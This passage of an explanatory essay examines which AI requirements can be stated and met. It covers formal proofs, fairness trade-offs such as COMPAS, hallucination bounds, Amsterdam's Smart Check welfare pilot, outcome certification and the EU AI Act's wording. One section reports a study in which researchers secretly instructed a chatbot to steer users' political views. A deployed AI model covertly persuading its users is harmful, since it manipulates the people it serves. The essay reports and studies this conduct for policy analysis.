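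The usual question for an image network is also narrower than the one about aircraft. The verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel of a particular image changes by no more than a small amount, which is useful against certain attacks. But if the network has missed a tumor on a scan, the proof shows only that it would also miss the tumor on slightly altered versions of that scan. The diagnosis itself can't be proved correct because no formula defines what a tumor looks like.

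### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a much more ambitious use of proof in AI. It would combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

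An insulin pump run by an AI would be a fairly natural use of formal proof. The world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and the specification would state the range it must stay in. The verifier would prove that the pump keeps it in that range with at least a stated probability. A large opaque model could propose each dosing plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof and block any plan without a valid one. Because the proof wouldn't have to cover the inside of the AI, the size of the model would matter much less.

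Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 critique of such proposals, objected that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. They are only as good as the description of the world they start from, and he thought nobody has a good enough description for the most serious AI threats. For instance, to prove that a machine for making DNA can never produce a dangerous virus, someone would need a reliable model of what any DNA sequence does in a human body. Littlewood and Strigini had made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, "rather than to the product itself in the real world".

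Supporters can reply that an inexact world model is enough if it includes its own uncertainty, or if it describes a range of possible worlds and the system must be safe in all of them. Engineers already reason this way about bridges. If the pump's designers don't know exactly how a patient responds to insulin, they can prove that the plan is safe for every response within a generous range. This reply is convincing for pumps and power grids, where people know roughly what can happen, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a model of how a piece of advice will affect someone's marriage. If the range were wide enough to include everything that might happen, almost nothing the assistant could do would be provably safe.

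Another objection to proofs about software was that they took experts years to write. That objection is weakening now that AI systems write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small program checks each step in the same way whoever wrote it.

Developers must still state correctly what should be proved. If the specification for a sorting program says only that its output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A pump that never delivers any insulin satisfies a rule against overdoses. Other mistakes are harder to see. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, meaning programs that run across several computers, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from the specifications,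 the verification tools and wrong assumptions about the surrounding software. They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

That result is encouraging for proof, but it is also a warning about everything around the proof. If AI makes proofs take almost no effort, people's time will be better spent reading specifications. Someone who knows about diabetes has to decide whether what was proved about the insulin pump is what patients need, because a proof checker can't judge that.

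### When fairness has several definitions

Stating a requirement precisely can also reveal that nobody can meet it. The best-known example is COMPAS, the risk assessment program from the *Loomis* case. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labeled about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 percent of white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were roughly right. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when recorded reoffending rates differ between two groups, as they did here, an imperfect predictor whose high-risk label is equally accurate for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them.

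Her argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for every group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who will reoffend but whom the program fails to flag.

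In any group, the program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group whom the program flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who will not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

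| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. The developer could raise the other group's false-positive rate to 20 percent, but if the program still missed the same share of reoffenders there, it would flag 160 people wrongly and 160 correctly. A flag would then be right 50 percent of the time in that group, compared with 80 percent in the group with the higher base rate. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but only perfect prediction or equal base rates would remove the conflict. The same arithmetic applies to human judges, although nobody usually collects the figures.

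The conflict is less severe than people sometimes suggest, because it rules out exact equality on all three measures, and a standard can allow some tolerance. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.45, the same formula gives false-positive rates of 20 and about 16 percent. A system could meet a rule that allowed a gap of five percentage points in that case, but not with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

The base rates may also be wrong, because courts know who was arrested again but not who committed another crime. If police arrest people in one neighborhood more readily for the same behavior, the measured base rate there is too high, and a program can repeat that bias while looking equally accurate for both groups. The identity still holds for the recorded figures, but a legislature that sets a fairness standard has to decide whether to trust those figures as well as which measure matters most.

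### Never wrong, or always ready to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, proves a lower bound on how often a base model makes false statements, usually called hallucinations. A base model has only learned to imitate a large body of text, and its developer has not yet trained it further to be helpful. The proof compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of telling true statements from false ones. A language model can act as a judge of statements by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If the available data make judging hard, the model must also write falsehoods, at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus some correction terms.

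The bound is easiest to understand for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Turing's wartime work on codes. When many items appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more that are not in the sample. A model can only guess at birthdays missing from its training text, and with 365 days to choose from, it will almost always guess wrong.

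The bound does not make false statements inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it covers and said "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't apply to this program because declining doesn't count as an error, and because the program no longer imitates the text it learned from, in which people rarely answer a question by admitting ignorance. The bound therefore describes a conflict between never being wrong and always giving an answer.

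Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They suggest stating a confidence level in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. At a level of 75 percent, a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 3. A model that was exactly 75 percent sure would then gain nothing on average by answering (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0), and a less confident one would score better by declining.

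In 2025 OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the difference by comparing two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model declined 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer one declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. By the usual score, which counts only right answers, the older model was slightly better, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a regulator only capped the error rate, a model that declined every question would pass. An achievable standard for factual accuracy therefore needs both a maximum share of wrong answers and a minimum share of questions answered, measured on questions like the ones people will ask.

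## Does a well-designed system ensure acceptable effects on society?

A developer can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers before releasing it and keep working until the rate is acceptable. The developer has much less influence over how the chatbot affects the people who use it. A chatbot with a low error rate might help students learn faster, or they might let it do their homework and learn less.

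A system's error rate is a property of its design, but its social impact, such as its effect on learning, depends on who uses it, for what, on what scale, and how other people respond. Suppose a translation program gets 99 percent of sentences right. Clients might use it instead of hiring translators, or lower prices could lead companies to translate so much more that translators gain work checking the results. No test before release will show which of these will happen, though the program's maker can forecast the effect, watch for it, and change or withdraw the product.

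The European expert group's list combines requirements that are mostly about design, such as technical robustness, with requirements that are mostly about impact, such as societal well-being. Several requirements involve both. A provider can build a stop button, but the staff have to press it in time. Energy use also depends partly on users. If a company halves the energy its model needs for each answer and people then ask three times as many questions, total consumption rises by half.

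Besides military uses, Kieseberg and colleagues had other reasons for leaving societal and environmental well-being out of Controllable AI. They thought its meaning depends on how a system is used and that opinions about it may depend on ideology. It also fits badly with a method for detecting and correcting faults, because a system can harm society while working normally. These are good reasons not to expect engineers to build well-being into a product, but somebody still has to deal with the effects.

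### Is safety a property of the machine?

Safety engineers have long argued that even safety depends on more than the machine itself. Nancy Leveson of MIT wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property". *System safety engineering* (2014) explains her view that accidents rarely come from the failure of one component and more often come from components interacting in ways nobody intended. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its legs sent a brief signal as they unfolded and the software treated it as a landing and shut off the engines in mid-air. The signal was normal, and the software did what its designers had specified.

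The system can also include people. For radiation therapy, *Safety III* (2026) counts the diagnosis, treatment plan and hospital procedures as parts of the system, along with the device that emits the radiation.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and that attributing them to a tool is a category error. Suppose a program advises judges on whom to detain before trial. Its maker guarantees that, among defendants who would return to court if released, it recommends detaining 20 percent in each of two groups. If judges follow all these recommendations for one group but reject half of them for the other, they needlessly detain 20 percent of these defendants in the first group and 10 percent in the second. The court is then treating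 the groups unequally even though the program meets its guarantee.

The program may also change how judges work. Selbst and colleagues suggest that some judges will defer to its scores because they look rigorous, while others will resist a private company's influence on their decisions. At sentencing, a score for the risk of reoffending could lead judges to give that risk more weight than rehabilitation, which has no score.

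"Category error" seems slightly too strong, because the program's own error rates matter and its maker can change them. If it recommended detaining twice as many harmless people from one group, judges who trusted it would treat that group unfairly. Balanced error rates make a fair court more likely but can't guarantee one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades people to click on a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no information about where the link leads. The model could rule out phishing only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.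 They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some protective measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Developments since then support him. In early 2024, models mostly produced text for people to use, but people can now ask an AI agent to write a phishing email and build the fake bank website it links to. An agent given both tasks has enough information to recognize the fraud, so its developer can train it to refuse. A careful criminal could still give the two tasks to separate agents.

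Even a measured error rate can depend on the setting. The medical software company Epic sells a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. This design fault became apparent only when hospitals used the tool.

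### Amsterdam's fair algorithm

The city of Amsterdam tried harder than most organizations to get both the design and the effects right. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

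In 2019, Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the model and jointly reported on it. Their main story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the measurements.

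In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, which can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people, and be right more often. The city predicted savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

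The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed to the result. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56.

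The city also planned for human oversight. Its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps after the model flagged an application. One employee would check whether the application needed investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide. The city wrote work instructions meant to keep employees from trusting the model too much, and planned to train them in using its results. It also assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The project covered most of the items on either the European or the American list of requirements.

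For fairness, the city needed a measure. It chose the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse calculated this measure and three others for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 18% | 14% |
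| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 44% | 26% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch applicants. When base rates differ this much, no imperfect model can equalize all the measures.

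The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

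To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among cases that had not needed it, they did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the correction also widened the gap between parents, a group the city had not examined, and other applicants.

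### What happened in the live pilot

The city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was about as likely to be right. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so the bias had reversed since the first test. It was also more likely to wrongly flag parents.

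Lighthouse could explain part of this. More than half of the cases the model had learned from needed investigation, while the caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A threshold suited to the training cases was probably too low for the second group, and the city could have fixed that by raising it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. It was in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier bias, so the mix of applicants, or the way investigators judged them, may have contributed to both biases.

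Chance may also have played a part. If, for example, the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 1,600 applicants, and half of the applicants were women, a 22 percent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would have needed about 7,000 applications, or more than a year at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months. He said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

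A comparison group would have helped, but the published accounts differ on whether there was one. The main story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse's analysis, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If so, the city could not know whether caseworkers would have flagged the same people that summer.

In November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, though its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision.

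In Amsterdam, explainability and a successful bias test did not ensure an acceptable effect on applicants. The case is also evidence that a city can manage a system's social impact. Amsterdam started small, measured the results and stopped, while the authorities in the child care scandal made false accusations over six years.

### The objections of the people affected

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others, had told the city to stop long before the pilot. It first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021, and its comments led the designers to use fewer inputs and to exclude age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. In its account on Open Research Amsterdam,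 the city mentions that the council "provided valuable input", but not that the council asked it to stop.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had wanted to know whether the system would be to their advantage or disadvantage. They could not have learned this from a low error rate. A more accurate model would have spared some people an investigation, but recipients would still have faced more automated suspicion. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients with their claims, expected mistakes to be harder to correct because officials would hide "behind digital walls".

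Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting the bias against migrants as a group might leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system could use similar data and methods and make similar mistakes, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

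De Koning thought the council would never have approved Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may have been right that they would never have approved it, but they had a reasonable objection that no bias test could meet. They also acknowledged that the caseworkers discriminated. They wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living.

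### One percentage point or twenty-one

Smart Check's effects changed when the city moved it from old applications to new ones. A chatbot's effects can vary much more, because its users decide what to talk about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change its users' views, with 3,160 people who used one the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and this continued for eight weeks. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot during those weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

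The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. On a broader scale of three questions, the effect of hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

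In a separate experiment, people had a single persuasive conversation with one of the two models behind the chatbot, and both models changed people's opinions substantially. In ordinary use, however, the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 percent of the participants in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the message. Those who did changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because the chatbot typically gave the subject 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversations.

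The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but measured the effect of many hidden arguments weeks later, and opinions can drift back in that time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opportunity for a hidden argument in the previous 24 hours, the effect of the hidden arguments was about three times the average, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The two chatbots also had different instructions, so the experiment varied more than the manner of use.

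A developer that tested only how persuasive its model is in a set conversation would greatly overestimate this risk. It could underestimate others, for instance if millions of people started asking the model how to vote. A real shift of 1 point among 10 million voters would be 100,000 people, which could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects, however, on issues where people have firmer opinions. Users also rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased than the unmodified chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

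### Forecasting, watching and correcting

Since nobody can test a social impact in advance, organizations have to forecast it and then check what happens. The AI Act's method of forecasting is the fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27). Before first using most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, a public body must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harms occur. The duty also applies to private providers of public services and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it has not yet taken effect.

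Amsterdam had already completed a Dutch assessment of this type. A minister told parliament, in an answer published on the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen, that the assessment was a voluntary way to map and reduce risks to human rights. Amsterdam's assessment did not stop the bias from returning, and the reversal of the bias would have been hard to forecast. An assessment is more useful for asking whether to build a system at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed building the system but had no power to stop the project.

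Once a system is in use, Article 72 of the Act requires its provider to collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is on the market. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must monitor it and tell the provider about risks. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

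Incident reports work well for events such as crashes, but much less well for gradual or statistical harms. In Amsterdam, each case in which the model wrongly flagged a woman looked like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern appeared only when someone counted the errors. A 1-point shift in opinion produces no incident to report. An organization needs a comparison group and a large sample to detect such effects. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison and still could not distinguish a 1-point shift from no shift on the question about monthly payments.

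Monitoring also covers only what someone has decided to measure. The city's bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children, so Lighthouse, rather than the city, found the bias against parents. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse could therefore check a public system without seeing private files, but it had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

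Even good monitoring finds a harm only after someone has suffered it. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. That is a strong argument for small pilots and for decisions that officials can reverse. Officials can correct a late payment fairly easily, but a family that lost its home over a false accusation may never recover.

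### Certifying outcomes

The Digital Trust Council, which promotes independent certification of AI, wants to judge systems by what happens after release. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the council published in July, distinguishes outputs from outcomes. Outputs are results in controlled settings, such as benchmark scores and fairness measures. Outcomes are the effects of a system in use on people, institutions and the environment over time. The paper compares ten laws, standards and other tools, including the AI Act and NIST's framework, and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

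They propose that independent organizations certify systems at several levels. The lowest level would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have, and each higher level would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. Their models include LEED, which rates how environmentally sound buildings are, and SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that became almost compulsory because large customers began to insist on it. They argue that without certification, buyers can't tell careful companies from those that only advertise their care, so careful companies earn nothing extra for the expense.

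That diagnosis is plausible, but the Council has an interest in the remedy, since wider certification would probably increase its influence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that the industry can capture certifiers, and they ask for public-interest governance and disclosure of conflicts of interest. They also concede that buyers may care more about price. They argue for a certification scheme but offer no trial showing that certified AI systems have better outcomes than others.

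Demanding proof of benefit is also more reasonable for some systems than for others. People who choose a translation program can judge for themselves whether it helps. Welfare applicants cannot choose whether their city screens them with an algorithm, so the city owes them evidence that the algorithm does more good than harm.

Deciding who should have to meet an outcome standard is harder. Suppose two hospitals buy the same tumor-detection program. One treats patients within a week of diagnosis and the other has a six-month waiting list, so deaths fall only at the first. A certifier that rejected the program because of the second hospital's results would penalize the maker for the hospital's waiting list, but approving it because of the first hospital's results would mislead the second. A meaningful certificate would have to cover the program as used in a particular hospital, which would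 be expensive, and the certificate would not apply to other hospitals.

Rewarding outcomes can also change whom an organization serves. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals shifted toward healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. A company that needed good outcomes to earn a certificate might similarly sell its AI system only to well-run hospitals.

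Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that could help here. It assigns responsibility to whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. The maker of a tumor program can most easily test it, state the conditions under which it works, and fix the faults that users report, while the hospital can most easily ensure that patients get treatment. Amsterdam played both roles. It built the model, set the threshold, decided what a flag would lead to, and could stop using it, so the city could fairly be held to an outcome standard. Such a standard might have required the model to cause fewer needless investigations than caseworkers did on the applications they handled in the same months, with the gap between groups kept within a stated limit. The Participation Council would probably still have objected, because it opposed the screening itself.

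A company that runs a chatbot also has considerable control over it, since the company writes the instructions and can study the conversations. The company could fairly be held responsible for secretly using the chatbot to promote a policy, but not for everything people do after talking to it. Outsiders could detect secret promotion by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

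Effects on employment may be outside any single company's control. If ten companies sell good translation programs and translators lose work, none of the ten could have prevented the loss by withdrawing its own program. A government may need to pay for retraining or change its taxes, however well the companies designed their programs.

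## How does the EU AI Act word duties that cannot be fully met?

Fuller warned lawmakers against rules that demand the impossible. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained at least one such rule and perhaps three. It required providers of high-risk systems to use data without errors, enable overseers to understand the systems fully, and reduce risks as far as possible. Lawmakers softened all three duties before they adopted the Act in 2024.

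The table compares the draft with the law as it stood in July 2026.

| Subject | Draft of 2021 | Law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for training and testing | "free of errors and complete" | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" and for the intended purpose |
| Overseers | Able to "fully understand" what the system can and cannot do | Able to "properly understand" the relevant parts of this |
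| Risks the provider must look for | Known and foreseeable | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" |
| Reducing risks through design | "as far as possible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Risk that remains | "judged acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |

French lawyers distinguish between an obligation of result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel, and an obligation of means, such as a surgeon's duty to treat a patient carefully, whether or not the treatment works. The changes to the Act mostly turned obligations of result into obligations of means. Companies can meet the new duties, but an inspector now has to judge how hard a company tried, which is more difficult than checking whether it succeeded.

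### What each change does

Hardly any real dataset could have met the draft's requirement. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined ten datasets widely used to test AI and estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. A company with perfect data would also have had trouble proving it. Suppose it rechecked 3,000 of its 100,000 labeled scans at random and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, it could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 label in 1,000 was wrong, so up to about 100 scans could still be mislabeled. The draft was also hard to reconcile with privacy techniques that deliberately add small errors to data to prevent people from being identified. Under the preamble of the adopted Act, the data requirement should not affect the use of such techniques.

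The new wording makes the duty depend on the system's purpose. A set of 30,000 scans that includes only 30 children may be good enough for a program that hospitals will use only on adults. But "to the best extent possible" sets no point at which a provider can stop checking for errors. A second radiologist checking every label would probably find a few more mistakes, and so would a third. The provider decides when the data are good enough, and an inspector may later disagree. The non-binding summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "to the best extent possible" and still describes the data as "free of errors".

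The change from "fully" to "properly" matters most for systems such as general-purpose chatbots, whose limits nobody fully understands. For a tumor program, proper understanding might only mean knowing that its maker never tested it on children. The draft also called for overseers to be able to deal with anomalies "as soon as possible". The final text on the European Commission's page about human oversight omits that phrase. The provider decides what to explain in its instructions, and the organization that uses the system must choose overseers who are competent to apply them.

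The changes to the rules on risk are larger than they look. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text, which covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. This spares the maker of a tumor program from answering for a hospital's waiting list. But it might also reward helplessness. A company that found no reasonable way to stop its hiring program from favoring people who resemble past employees could argue that the article did not apply to that risk. An inspector could answer that a warning to employers would reduce the risk, so the article did apply. (The rules on data cover bias separately, so the company would not escape entirely.)

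Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose, but the provider chooses the thresholds. A company might decide that its tumor-detection program may miss at most 5 percent of tumors. Because it must decide before the test, it can't pick a convenient limit after seeing the results. It could still choose 15 percent in advance, and the article gives no figure for judging whether that is too lenient.

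Article 9 requires risks to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges them. Other articles put that duty on the provider. For most of the listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider also checks its own compliance before it sells the system. The authorities can then demand the documents, reach a different conclusion and impose a fine. The European Parliament had wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with outside experts and affected groups involved where relevant, but the final article includes neither requirement.

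Lawmakers also weakened the Act's AI literacy duty in 2026. Article 4 had required companies to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A company could have tested whether its staff had reached a sufficient level, but it can now comply by offering a course, even if they learn little from it.

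The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, and even this ban depends partly on the provider's effort. The developer of a general image model cannot guarantee that no user will obtain such a picture. The ban therefore covers systems intended to produce them. It covers other systems only if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or "sufficiently" reduce their likelihood, again with no numerical threshold.

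### The lesson from medical devices

The softer wording was partly a concession to industry, but there was also a good argument that the strict wording on risk would not have worked. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) made this argument in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, while lawmakers were still negotiating. They pointed out that a company can always take one more precaution, so a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" never ends. Every precaution also costs money or makes the product less useful. For example, cars would kill far fewer people if nobody drove faster than 5 kilometers an hour, but they would be of little use.

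The draft AI Act took its wording on reducing risks from European medical device law, but left out the definition that limits the duty and makes it workable there. Under the current medical devices regulation, makers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, an electrosurgical unit cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering the power makes it safer, but below a certain level it no longer cuts, so the maker does not have to go that far.

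The Commission had already tried a stricter reading of "as far as possible" on makers of medical devices. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, used to treat the phrase as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets makers consider costs while giving much more weight to safety. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 required makers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

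Two years later, a group representing the organizations that certify devices reported that the change had created uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. Other commentators doubted that any business would ignore costs completely. Some consultants advised makers to put any analysis of a risk's economic impact in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this as advice to conceal the analysis. They argue that a rule that leads companies to hide how they make decisions is a poor way to make products trustworthy.

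The certifiers' complaint is the strongest part of this evidence, because they had to apply the rule and could not tell what it required. The advice about separate documents is weaker, because a company might honestly keep its business risks in another file so that they do not influence its safety decisions. The evidence concerns confusion and paperwork, and does not show whether patients were better or worse off under the strict rule.

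In practice, medical device makers showed that they had reduced risks as far as possible by showing that their precautions were "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this nearly circular. The Commission's draft request for AI standards defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, but did not make clear whether standards had to follow it or would determine it. For medical devices, the term seems to mean current good practice in the industry. If AI companies took the same approach, they would probably follow the practice of the largest among them. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, because it was worried about competition from OpenAI. A duty tied to industry practice could therefore weaken whenever the leading companies rushed to compete.

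Fraser and Bello y Villarino conceded that the strict wording had some advantages. It made clear to companies that Europe would not tolerate recklessness, and it might have discouraged them from resolving every doubt in favor of the cheaper option. But they preferred a test of reasonableness like the one courts use in negligence cases. The result would depend on how likely and how severe a harm would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They wanted safety to count for more than cost, and doubts to be resolved in favor of caution, to keep companies from abusing the test.

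### What counts as acceptable now?

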